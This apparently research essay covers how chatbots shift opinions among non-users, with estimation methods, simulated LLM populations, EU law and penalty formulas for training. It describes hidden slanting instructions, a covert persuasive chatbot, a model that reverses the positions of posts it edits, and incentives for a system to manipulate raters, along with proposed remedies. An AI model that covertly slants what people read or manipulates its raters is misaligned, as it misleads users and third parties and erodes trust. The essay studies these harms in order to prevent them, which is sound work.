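Panel averages are more useful when researchers assign the chatbot at random. Yu, Airoldi and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure*, show that researchers can then estimate the effect of universal use without knowing the network, provided they measured average opinion beforehand. The method assumes that each extra user adds a fixed amount to each other person's outcome, which holds under the averaging models. If a random share $r$ of the town has the chatbot, the average opinion rises by $r$ times the effect of universal use. In the earlier example, giving the chatbot to 25% of people raised the average by 3 points, so the estimate is 3 / 0.25 = 12 points, which equals the true effect.

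Dividing by the share of people who use the chatbot also magnifies errors. If a news story raises support for the tram by 1 point during the trial, the estimate for universal use is off by 4 points at 25% use and by 12.5 points at 8%. A developer who only wants the effect at the current level of use can skip the division, but still has to separate that effect from the effect of the news. When people choose whether to use the chatbot, the estimate for universal use is also biased, since users may be more or less influential than average.

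*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) proposes expanding use in steps and measuring outcomes at each one. Researchers can then fit a curve instead of assuming a straight line, but predicting far beyond the data is risky. If average opinion has risen by 0.8 points at 10% use and 2.0 at 20%, a quadratic curve predicts a rise of 26 points at 100%. If the second measurement had been 1.9, the predicted rise would be 21.5 points. Shirani and Bayati (2023), in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*, also use measurements from several periods, and model how effects spread from person to person until opinions settle. They tested their method on five simulated scenarios.

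Without randomization, an analyst can compare regions with different levels of use before and after a model update. This comparison includes the effect on non-users, but the differences are likely to be small. If an update shifts users' opinions by 2 points, and 40% of one region and 20% of another use the chatbot, average opinion should change by 0.4 points more in the first region. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting that difference would take about 88,000 respondents per region. Even with that many, a local scandal in the same month could shift opinion in one region by more than the update did, so comparing many pairs of regions would help more than surveying more people in two regions.

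### What an ordinary trial estimates when ties are unknown

Developers will often have only a randomized trial among their users, some of whom may know each other. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, examined what such a trial measures when nobody knows who influences whom. As the sample grows, the usual difference in average outcomes between the groups approaches the average direct effect, which is the average effect of changing one person's own treatment while others' treatments vary as they do in the trial. This holds as long as most participants do not share a common influence, so it can fail if one popular participant sways nearly everybody else.

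Sävje and colleagues also warn that the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow, and that pairing people who influence each other biases the estimate. Suppose the chatbot moves its user's opinion by 8 points and a housemate's by 4. If researchers give the chatbot to one person in every household and use the other as the control, they find a difference of 4 points, half the direct effect.

These results do not give an estimate of the effect of universal use. Sävje and colleagues cite a proof that no method can reliably estimate it under conditions as general as theirs. Yu and colleagues can estimate it because they assume that effects are additive and that researchers know the baseline.

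### Friends who are missing from the data

Sometimes a developer can see part of the network, such as who follows whom on a social platform it owns. Egami, in *Spillover Effects in the Presence of Unobserved Networks* (2020), worked out the error that results when people also influence each other through ties the researcher cannot see, such as meeting face to face. If spillover grows in proportion to the share of friends treated, the estimated effect of the visible network is too large by

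$$\lambda \times \pi \times (g_H - g_L).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effect of having all of one's unseen contacts treated instead of none, $\pi$ is the average share of unseen contacts who also appear in the visible network, and $g_H$ and $g_L$ are the shares of visible contacts treated in the two groups being compared. Randomizing the treatment does not remove this error.

Suppose Ben's opinion rises by 3 points if all his online contacts use the chatbot and by another 5 if everyone he meets in person does. If 40% of the people he meets are also online contacts, comparing people like him when all or none of their online contacts use the chatbot gives an estimate of 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 points. This overstates the online influence of 3 points and understates the combined effect of 8. The underestimate matters more to a developer who wants to count all spillover.

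Egami also derives limits that do not require proportional effects. If average outcomes are $m_H$ and $m_L$ in the groups with more and fewer treated visible contacts, the effect of the visible network lies between

$$\frac{m_H}{B} - B\,m_L \quad\text{and}\quad B\,m_H - \frac{m_L}{B}, \qquad B = \frac{R\,M}{R+M-1}.$$

The analyst has to choose two ratios. $R$ is the largest factor by which the probability of any level of unseen exposure can differ between the groups, and $M$ is the largest factor by which unseen exposure can multiply the average outcome. If the group averages are 50 and 40, the plain estimate is 10 points. If both ratios are at most 1.25, the effect is between 6.3 and 13.7. If both can be as high as 1.5, it is between −0.6 and 20.7, so the data no longer show an effect. Because these limits rely on ratios, they suit counts and rates better than opinion scales, where the zero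 point is arbitrary.

An analyst may also know every tie but be wrong about how influence works. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (Schröder, Oprescu and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on the direct effect and the spillover under three such mistakes: giving friends equal weight when some matter more, choosing the wrong threshold, and ignoring friends of friends. For example, someone with ten friends who each have a 20% chance of using the chatbot has a 32% chance of knowing at least three users. If the true threshold is two users, the chance of reaching it is 62%, and if it is four, the chance is 12%. Schröder and colleagues calculate the limits from the ratios between such probabilities.

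Related methods handle wrong or missing ties. *Learning to Bound Spill-over Effect under Structural Uncertainty* (2026) produces a cautious and an optimistic estimate for people whose recorded ties may be wrong. *Identification and Estimation of Heterogeneous Interference Effects under Unknown Network* (2025) estimates spillover between groups when researchers cannot see the influence network. The method assumes that this network divides people into the same communities as a network they can see. A chatbot company with no network data cannot use any of these methods on its own.

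### Reporting a range

Such a company can start with the limits that the averaging model itself imposes. Suppose everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5, and 8% of adults receive a lasting push of 9.4 points. If nobody listens to the users, they keep half of the push and pass nothing on. If everyone listens only to users, the users keep all of it and everybody else moves half as far. The survey about discussion partners then narrows the range:

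| What the analyst assumes | Users' average downstream weight | Average shift, all adults (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who listens to whom | 0.5 to 6.75 | 0.38 to 5.1 |
| Users receive 0.8 to 1.6 times the average attention | about 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.68 to 0.98 |
| Users are of typical influence | 1 | 0.75 |

The middle row covers the survey in which the average answer was 0.32 people out of five. The lower end of its range applies if respondents know about all their friends' chatbot use, and the upper end if they know about half of it. One short survey question thus removes most of the uncertainty about the network.

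Uncertainty about the push can easily be larger. The 9.4-point figure comes from chatbots instructed to persuade. If the push in ordinary use could be as low as 1 point, the middle range becomes 0.07 to 0.98. A developer in this position would learn more from a better trial among its users than from more detailed data on their social networks.

### Towns simulated with language models

It is cheaper to simulate the non-users by having language models play the residents of a town. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions. Three models played people with different backgrounds, who discussed 50 controversial statements over seven rounds, with or without an AI adviser. A neutral adviser changed the final ratings on a five-point scale by 0.069 points on average in mixed groups and by 0.123 in groups of similar people.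 An adviser that was told to disagree and could see each person's profile changed them by 0.211 in mixed groups.

The three models gave fairly similar results on average, but for individual statements their results correlated at only 0.30 to 0.38. A developer who wanted to know the effect on one question, such as a tram bond, could get a different answer by switching models. All the simulated people consulted the adviser, so the study has no non-users. Grisold and Schneider present their findings as hypotheses to test on people.

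Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found an even starker difference between models. They had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced, with half starting in strong agreement and half in strong disagreement. When the two camps mixed, agents based on a small Llama model mostly moved towards agreement. On the same networks, agents based on a small Gemma model hardly moved until the researchers told them what their neighbours thought.

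*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with the averaging models. Groups of 30 LLM agents exchanged posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and the study fitted several opinion models to the results. The agents drifted towards an opinion that depended on the language model and the topic, regardless of their starting opinions. Including this drift in the models reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04.

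The drift matters for spillover because it acts like an outside source whose opinion never changes. If we ignore a term for like-mindedness that barely improved the fit, the fitted weights imply that downstream weights in these groups average at most 0.12 instead of 1, so nearly all of any change to an agent's starting opinion would disappear. A developer who tested a persuasive chatbot on such a town might conclude that its influence fades quickly, when the simulated residents were actually returning to opinions they had acquired in training.

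Unlike simulated agents, people don't all share one built-in opinion, and they have reputations and friendships to protect. Probine and colleagues warn against substituting populations of agents for people without separate validation. Simulation is still useful for testing an estimation method. An analyst can simulate a town with known weights, hide the ties, and check whether the survey question recovers the right total. Simple averaging equations are enough for this.

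### The privacy of people who never signed up

A chatbot company could try to learn about non-users from what its users reveal. People upload their contacts, paste in emails and describe arguments with friends. If Maria asks how to persuade Ben, who hates driving, the company learns Ben's name, one of his attitudes and who is trying to influence him. Ben hasn't agreed to any of this, and a company that collected such details to measure its influence on him could also use them to increase it.

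Aggregated questions avoid much of the problem because respondents give counts instead of names, but the method of Breza and colleagues still requires basic information about every household. It can also estimate how central Maria and Ben each are in the town, even though it cannot reliably reveal whether they know each other. A list of the most influential residents may be more sensitive than a list of friendships, since a campaign could use it to choose whom to target.

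The covariance approach needs much less data. An independent pollster could ask a random sample about their discussion partners and give the developer only the average share of partners who use the chatbot. The developer could then combine that average with its own trial among users to estimate the total shift, without keeping individual records on people who never used the product.

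## Deciding which indirect effects should count against the system

A developer that can estimate how far a chatbot shifts opinion among non-users still has to decide how much of that shift to count against the system. Suppose a nurse learned years ago that healthy people over 60 should start taking aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack. She asks a chatbot whether they should, and it correctly tells her that US guidelines now advise against it because of the risk of bleeding. Her support for the practice falls by 40 points on a 100-point scale. Over the next year she explains the change to 200 patients, whose support falls by 15 points each, for a total spillover of 3,000 points.

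Suppose a company has secretly instructed its chatbot to favour the tram line in Maria's town. The chatbot moves Maria by 4 points and, through her, each of her three friends by 1 point, for a total of 7. Most people would object to this chatbot and welcome the one that taught the nurse, but a penalty based only on the size of the change would be far larger for the nurse's chatbot.

### Counting every change

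The main argument for counting every indirect effect is that non-users did not choose the exposure. Maria can switch to another chatbot, but her friends cannot opt out of a product they don't use, and they may not know that her arguments came from a chatbot. Counting every effect also means the developer doesn't have to judge which opinions are correct. It needs only the total shift among non-users, which it can estimate from a trial among users and a survey about discussion partners.

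In these two cases, the penalty is 3,040 points for informing the nurse and 7 for misleading Maria. Training with this penalty would favour vague answers, especially to nurses, teachers and journalists, because so many people listen to them. It might also penalize true claims more than false ones, since participants in Costello and colleagues' experiment were more willing to post against conspiracy theories than in favour of them.

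The friends' lack of choice is also a weaker argument than it seems. Maria's friends did not choose the newspapers she reads either, and few people would fine a newspaper for every opinion its readers pass on. The nurse's patients can ask where her advice comes from and check it, but Maria's friends cannot, because even Maria does not know about the hidden instruction. This is a good reason to measure the whole effect and to tell people about the instruction, but not to penalize the system for spreading accurate information.

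### Counting only what slant or deception produced

A developer could instead find the difference between the shift the system's answer caused and the shift an accurate, balanced answer would have caused, and count only that difference against the system. Nothing would then count against the nurse's chatbot, because its answer was already accurate. All 7 points would count against the tram chatbot if a balanced answer would have changed no one's opinion, but only 6 would count if a balanced answer would have moved Maria by 1 point and her friends not at all.

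This approach requires more information, because researchers have to know how non-users would respond to both answers. Velez and colleagues made the right comparison among users when they tested a chatbot with and without a hidden instruction. Repeating that comparison among users' friends would take a very large sample. A cheaper option is to audit the chatbot's answers for slant and then use a model to estimate how far the slant's effects spread.

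Someone also has to decide what counts as a balanced answer. Medical guidelines settle this for aspirin, but there are none for a tram line, and a supporter and an opponent would each find the other's summary slanted. X instructed Grok to challenge mainstream narratives "if necessary", which shows how easily a company could describe a slant as a correction.

If the chatbot had repeated the old advice about aspirin, it would have been an honest mistake, but 200 patients would still have received bad advice. A developer should therefore judge the answer by its accuracy and balance, whatever the reason for its faults.

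### Counting only what the system had an incentive to cause

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that does not require a definition of balance. It argues that ranking the political views a system should encourage may be impossible or unethical, so its method removes any reward the system could gain by changing people's views.

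Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, as with a person's political beliefs. The developer draws a diagram with arrows from the system's action to its consequences and from the consequences to the system's reward. If a chain of arrows runs from the action through someone's opinion to the reward, the system can have an incentive to change that opinion.

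A path-specific objective counts only the reward that arrives by other routes. It scores each possible action $a$ as

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $U$ is the reward, $\bar a$ is a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part of the world as it would have been under the default. The system still acts in the real world, but its score ignores any gain from having changed the delicate part.

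In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the short path is worth nothing, because the score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so the agent takes the long path. If it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. The method removes the agent's reason to push people, but the agent can still respond to what has already happened.

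The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose Maria gives higher ratings to a chatbot she agrees with. This week she would give a balanced answer 5 points and a slanted one 4, but the slanted answer would also raise her support for the tram from 40 to 60. Next week's rating is a tenth of her support:

| Answer | This week | Next week | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
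| Balanced | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Slanted | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted answer. The path-specific score is calculated as if Maria were still at 40 next week, so the balanced answer scores higher.

This method would not penalize the nurse's chatbot. The chatbot's answer gets a good rating because it is accurate, and what her patients later believe does not affect the score.

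The slanted chatbot changes Maria's opinion, but its reward may not depend on that change either. If the company rewards the model for following instructions, and one instruction is to promote the tram, the model earns its reward whether or not anybody changes their mind. Only the company then has an incentive to change opinion. Changing minds also earns no reward if raters simply prefer confident, one-sided answers, as they did in the example that introduced the side-effect penalty.

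Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. The slant in these two cases would therefore be unintentional on the model's part, but that doesn't lessen the effect on Maria's friends.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if incidental influence rarely does harm, a condition they call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically when faced with many competing influences. This argument is weaker if many of those influences come from the same chatbot.

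In their simulation of a recommendation system without stability, the simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

This approach needs the least information about non-users. If their opinions never affect the reward, the developer needs no data on them. If their opinions do affect it, the developer has to include those opinions in the delicate part. For example, Maria might give a writing assistant a higher rating when her letter persuades its reader. The developer would then have to estimate the rating she would have given if the reader had not changed their mind.

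Farquhar and colleagues suggest making such an estimate by simulating a default system, predicting how opinions usually develop, or assuming they stay as they were. For a single local question such as the tram, assuming no change may be good enough over a week or two. Over longer periods, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific score, so the developer also needs a simulation or further assumptions. The developer must also observe people's beliefs at least in part, which is hard even when they are users.

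### When users freely repeat what they heard

A developer might object that it is not responsible for what Maria tells her friends. She chose to bring up the tram, she could have checked the facts, and her friends could have disagreed. Under a similar principle in common law, another person's free and informed act can break the causal link between a defendant's conduct and a later harm.

This objection is convincing when the user knows what she is passing on. If Maria asks for a one-sided speech for a debate and then delivers it, she is mainly responsible for its effect on the audience. The objection is much weaker when the slant is hidden, because the user freely chooses to repeat the argument but doesn't know it is slanted. It is also weak when a user asks an assistant to correct her grammar and doesn't notice that it has made the opinion in her text stronger.

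The objection also depends on looking at one user at a time. The company cannot know whether Maria will mention the tram, but it can predict roughly how many people in a large group will repeat an argument. If a million users each have an independent 30% chance of repeating it, about 300,000 will, almost certainly give or take no more than 2,000. The company first has to measure the 30%, and a big news story could change it for everyone at once, but widespread repetition is still foreseeable. OpenAI's current rules for its models already use a foreseeability standard. They include accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions as part of minimizing harm, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

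Predictable effects can also be good. The company can predict just as well that nurses will teach their patients. Scale and predictability explain why a developer should answer for indirect effects at all, but the developer still needs a way to tell harmful effects from useful ones.

A training penalty handles the two cases best if it targets slant and inaccuracy. It should also count the resulting opinion shift among non-users, since a slant that spreads does more damage than one that stays with the user. Path-specific objectives are a useful addition when the reward depends on people's opinions, because they work even on questions where there is no agreement about what counts as balanced.

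### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. These are effects on a whole society, so in principle they include changes among people who never use the service.

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine under these rules and has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. The rules probably cover Maria's conversation if the chatbot searches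 the web for the tram's cost, but this is less clear if it answers without searching.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. Providers of these models must document how they trained and tested them. Providers of the largest models, generally those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

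Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that both laws leave slanted AI editing largely uncovered:

- Under the Digital Services Act, courts may not treat a slanted edit as a systemic risk, because it need not be illegal, false or misleading.
- The AI Act does not make clear whether providers have to test for slanted edits, and a slant is unlikely to qualify as a systemic risk under that law either.
- The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems cover those "intended to be used for influencing" elections or voting, which is not the stated purpose of a writing assistant.
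- The AI Act requires publishers to label some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

A newspaper that used AI to polish readers' letters about the tram would therefore probably not have to disclose this, as long as an editor checked the letters.

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but this is out of date for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make existing duties easier to enforce but do not extend them to slanted editing.

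Tsirtsis and colleagues think the AI Act might cover such systems if research showed that their design influences opinions or votes. Such evidence would help most with the rules on systemic risk, since proof that a writing assistant sways voters would not show that anyone intended it to. The Digital Services Act requires very large services to give approved researchers access to data on systemic risks. Researchers could use this data to study what users read and post, but they would still have to survey non-users.

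### OpenAI's rules on mass influence

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, includes "red lines" that cover influence on society. OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. The document also warns of a form of spillover, in which a model might share damaging false information about a person and social media could then amplify it.

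OpenAI revised these rules in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged. But OpenAI had lowered the rule on controlling side effects from a level nobody can override to one users can override. This probably matters little for opinions, since the side effects mentioned in the 2025 version are actions such as deleting a file or sending an email.

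Other rules address slant directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes a principle against "steering users with an agenda". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use hidden system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI would break that promise if it secretly instructed ChatGPT to promote the tram. If another company built a chatbot on OpenAI's models and added the same instruction, only the more general rules, such as the red line on manipulation, would apply.

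In the same document, OpenAI says it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Penalizing all indirect change would avoid such judgments but would also penalize useful teaching. Penalizing slant would require at least a judgment about balance.

The rules against manipulation and hidden agendas fit deliberate influence best. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the position of some posts although nobody had told it to. It is doubtful whether the red line on manipulation covers such edits, even if millions of people read them.

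## Writing a penalty that includes non-users, and testing it

To train a chatbot against slanted answers, a developer needs a formula that scores each answer. Since 2022, researchers have written several formulas to measure how an AI system changes its users, and a few newer ones count effects that pass from one person to another.

### Earlier penalties

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, designed a penalty for systems that choose which posts or videos a person sees next. If such a system maximizes engagement over a long period, it can gain by making people's tastes easier to satisfy. The method trains a model on users' past clicks to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. It then values each item a user picks in three ways:

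$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\,r(u_0) + \nu_2\,r(u_t^{\text{random}}).$$

Here $r(u)$ is the item's value to somebody with preferences $u$. The three sets of preferences are the user's current ones, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count. A recommender that changes people's tastes to suit its content scores well on the first term and badly on the others, as happened in the simulations:

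| Preferences used to value the items | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The simulated users never talked to each other, so there was no spillover to count.

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, looked at what a system's actions do to other people's knowledge and beliefs. In their main example, a robot cooks in a shared kitchen, and a person who comes in later cannot see inside the cupboards. An ordinary robot leaves the dishes in whichever cupboard is quickest to reach. The person looks in the old place first and loses 7 points on extra steps. To prevent this, the researchers changed the robot's reward for its last step to

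$$\alpha_1 r + \alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(h,s)\right],$$

where $r$ is the robot's own reward and $V(h,s)$ is what the person can expect to achieve, given what they have observed ($h$) and how things really are ($s$). The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ balance the two. The robot then gave up 4 points of its own to put everything back.

This formula counts a false belief only if it makes the person's task harder, and it requires some idea of what the person is trying to do. Neither requirement suits an opinion about a tram line. Klassen and colleagues also leave open what to do when many people have conflicting aims.

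Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalized false beliefs directly. If $\phi_j$ is 1 when statement $j$ is true and 0 when it is false, and $b_j$ is how strongly the listener believes it, the penalty for a conversation with $n$ messages from the speaker is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_j \left|\phi_j - b_j^{\text{after}}\right| - \sum_j \left|\phi_j - b_j^{\text{before}}\right|\right).$$

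The paper compares this with a measure that counts every change of belief, whether the person was taught or misled. For the nurse who learned that the advice on aspirin had changed, the second measure would be large, while the first would be negative because the nurse ended up closer to the truth.

Abdulhai and colleagues used their penalty to train a small Llama model that played a seller describing a house. It scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, compared with 0.49 for the standard version, but its task score also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. Another language model played the buyer, and the test included no third party who could hear about the house. The penalty requires a known $\phi_j$ for each statement, so it would suit medical advice but not opinions such as "the town should build a tram line".

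Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, built a recommender that accounts for the network without knowing who talks to whom. It estimates users' opinions from their clicks, varies its recommendations slightly at random, and tracks how everyone's estimated opinion responds. From these responses, it gradually fills in a table of how far one user's final opinion moves when the content shown to another user changes by one unit. Each column covers the content shown to one user, and its sum is that user's downstream weight for recommended content.

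With 15 simulated users, this recommender produced about 9.3% less polarization and 1.3% more clicks than a version that ignored the network. The method would be hard to scale, because its table has 225 entries for 15 users and would have a trillion for a million users, and because users had to report their opinions during the training phase. The method also covers only people who click, so it would leave out Maria's friends.

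In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) penalize the distance between people's opinions and the opinions they would have reached in the same network without a recommender. They assume the designer knows the network and everyone's opinions. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), designs recommenders that need only local information about the network.

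Chandrasekaran and colleagues also penalize extreme opinions, as do Mariano and Frasca. A chatbot developer should leave that part out, because it rewards the system for moving people towards the middle.

### Three formulas

The penalties below all have the form $R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda D$ and differ in how they calculate $D$. They count only slant, so the push $p_i$ here is the part of user $i$'s opinion change that an accurate, balanced answer would not have caused.

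The first multiplies each user's push by an estimate of that user's downstream weight:

$$D_1 = \sum_{i} \hat d_i\,|p_i|.$$

A developer could compute it in four steps:

1. Randomly give users either the current model or a version that answers in a balanced way, and survey them right after the conversation. Multiply the difference by the share of such changes that lasts.
2. Train a second model to predict the push from the text of a conversation, because training requires a score for millions of conversations that nobody surveyed.
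3. Estimate downstream weights from a survey that asks people how many of their discussion partners use the chatbot.
4. Multiply each predicted push by the weight, and add up the results.

These weights apply to a single push. A writing assistant that slants every post needs the larger weight for repeated edits. When Maria's friends listen only to her and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5, Maria's weight is 2.33 for repeated edits, compared with 1.67 for a single push.

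The second penalty uses a model of how opinions spread, and compares everyone's final opinion with and without the system:

$$D_2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\hat x_k^{\text{with}} - \hat x_k^{\text{without}}\right|.$$

The developer fits the model's stubbornness values and influence weights to survey data, then runs the model with and without the predicted pushes. Both runs need the same starting opinions and, if people in the model meet at random, the same meetings. Otherwise, chance differences would be counted as effects of the pushes. Running this comparison after every conversation would be slow, so the developer could run it once for each candidate version of the chatbot.

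The penalty has to measure change against opinions in a town without the system. Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant whose reference point is its user's past, which moves as the user does. A penalty with that kind of reference point would miss slow change, because a push of one point a month would incur only a small penalty each month but add up to 12 points in a year.

Mariano and Frasca square the differences, which makes the mathematics easier but gives little weight to spillover. One person who shifts by 32 points adds 1,024 to the sum, more than the 1,000 added by 1,000 people who each shift by 1 point. Spillover usually consists of small changes in many people, so absolute differences are a better choice.

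The third penalty needs no data on people. If $\bar\beta_q$ is the average slant of the system's outputs on topic $q$, and $c$ is the most the developer will tolerate, then

$$D_3 = \sum_q \max\left(0,\ |\bar\beta_q| - c\right).$$

The developer can also use $c$ as a strict cap and release no version that exceeds it. To measure a writing assistant's slant, the developer can audit its edits as Tsirtsis and colleagues did. Because outputs vary, they used three wordings of the request and generated five responses to each. Their averages leave out reversals, so a developer should cap the share of reversals separately. For a chatbot, the developer can compare its answer with a balanced one.

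### Comparing them on four people

Suppose again that Maria's three friends listen only to her, she listens equally to them, and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5. An answer with a slant of 0.2 pushes either Maria or her friend Ben by 12 points.

| What the penalty counts | Maria is the user | Ben is the user |
|---|---|---|
| The push | 12 | 12 |
| The shift in the user's final opinion | 8 | 6.67 |
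| The push times downstream weight ($D_1$) | 20 | 9.33 |
| Everyone's predicted shift ($D_2$) | 20 | 9.33 |
| Slant in the answer ($D_3$ with $c = 0$) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure the full difference between the two cases. They give the same result here because only one person receives a push and the spread model averages opinions. Counting only the user's final opinion misses 12 of the 20 points when the user is Maria.

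Suppose that raters score the slanted answer 6 points higher than the balanced one, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. A penalty on the push alone subtracts 4.8 points, so training favours the slanted answer for both users. With $D_1$, the penalty is 8 points for Maria and 3.73 for Ben, so training favours the balanced answer for Maria but still favours the slanted one for Ben.

Downstream weights therefore help a developer who accepts some slant and wants to limit the damage, but they are less useful for eliminating slant. To make the balanced answer win for Ben too, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.64 with $D_1$, but only 0.5 with a penalty on the push alone. A cap on slant achieves this more directly, and also covers a user who sends a slanted draft without believing it. However, a cap allows the same slant in an answer to one person as in a letter that thousands will read. A developer could cap slant during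 training and use $D_1$ or $D_2$ to check how far any remaining slant spreads.

### Wrong weights

If the developer wrongly believes that all four friends listen to each other equally, everyone's estimated weight is 1, and $D_1$ is 12 for both users. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the model then gives the slanted answer to Maria as well, and the group's opinions shift by 20 points.

This mistake appears as a gap between the predicted and actual shifts among non-users. With the wrong network, the predicted shift is 1.71 points per friend, but the actual shift is 4. The developer can find such gaps by surveying the friends of users in a randomized trial and withholding the answers from the team that estimates the weights until that team has recorded its predictions. Detecting shifts this small takes many respondents, so the survey can check averages for large groups, such as the friends of the users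 with the highest and lowest estimated weights, but not the weight of any one user.

Simulation is cheaper. An analyst can create an artificial town, remove or rewire a third of its social ties, and train a simple system with a penalty calculated from the altered network. Running that system in the original town then shows how much the errors in the altered network matter.

Carroll and colleagues ran a similar check on their model of users. For an unpenalized recommender, the model estimated a combined score of 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. For a penalized one, it estimated 15.15, and the true score was 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly, but it was least accurate for the recommender that changed users most.

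### Opposite pushes that cancel

Suppose the chatbot pushes Ben 12 points towards the tram and another friend 12 points against it. Ben ends 6 points higher, the other friend 6 points lower, and Maria and the third friend stay where they were. A penalty on the signed total would be zero, although two people have moved further apart.

With absolute values, $D_2$ is 12 and $D_1$ is 18.67. $D_1$ is higher because it doesn't account for the two influences cancelling out when they reach Maria. In an averaging model, $D_1$ is never lower than $D_2$, so it is the more cautious measure.

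To detect cancellation in real data, researchers can group people by their opinion before the trial and report the shift in each group. They can also test the penalty on a chatbot instructed to argue for the tram with half of its users and against it with the rest. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot worked much like this, arguing against each participant's own view. The penalty should be well above zero for such a chatbot even if the average opinion hardly moves.

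The drawback of absolute values is that random errors no longer cancel either. If the true shift in a group is zero and the standard error is 3 points, the absolute value of the estimate will average about 2.4 points. Researchers can measure this false shift by randomly splitting the control group in two and comparing the halves, and then subtract it.

### Vaguer answers for well-connected users

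With $D_1$, the penalty for the same push can be far larger for one user than for another. It is about 16 times as large for the teacher whose thirty pupils listen only to her as for one of the pupils. If the chatbot can detect from a conversation that the user is a teacher, training may lead it to avoid giving her substantive answers. This should not happen if the developer measures slant perfectly, because accurate answers would then carry no penalty. In practice, the model that predicts pushes will sometimes misclassify useful information as slant.

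The earlier penalties suggest the loss could be noticeable. Carroll and colleagues' penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, and Abdulhai and colleagues' trained model scored about 25% lower on its task than the standard version. If the penalty depends on downstream weight, the people others rely on for information will bear much of the loss.

A developer can test for this by asking several hundred factual questions twice, once from a user who mentions teaching a class of thirty and once from a user who mentions living alone. Graders who do not know which version they are reading then score the answers for accuracy and completeness. The developer should repeat the test over time, since a gap may develop gradually. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) also treats fairness as a property of a system's long-run behavior.

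The simplest remedy is to use one average weight for all users of a product. The chatbot then gains nothing by treating the teacher differently, although the penalty no longer reflects how far her opinions spread. The developer can still use individual weights to evaluate a finished version before release.

### Influence through other topics and channels

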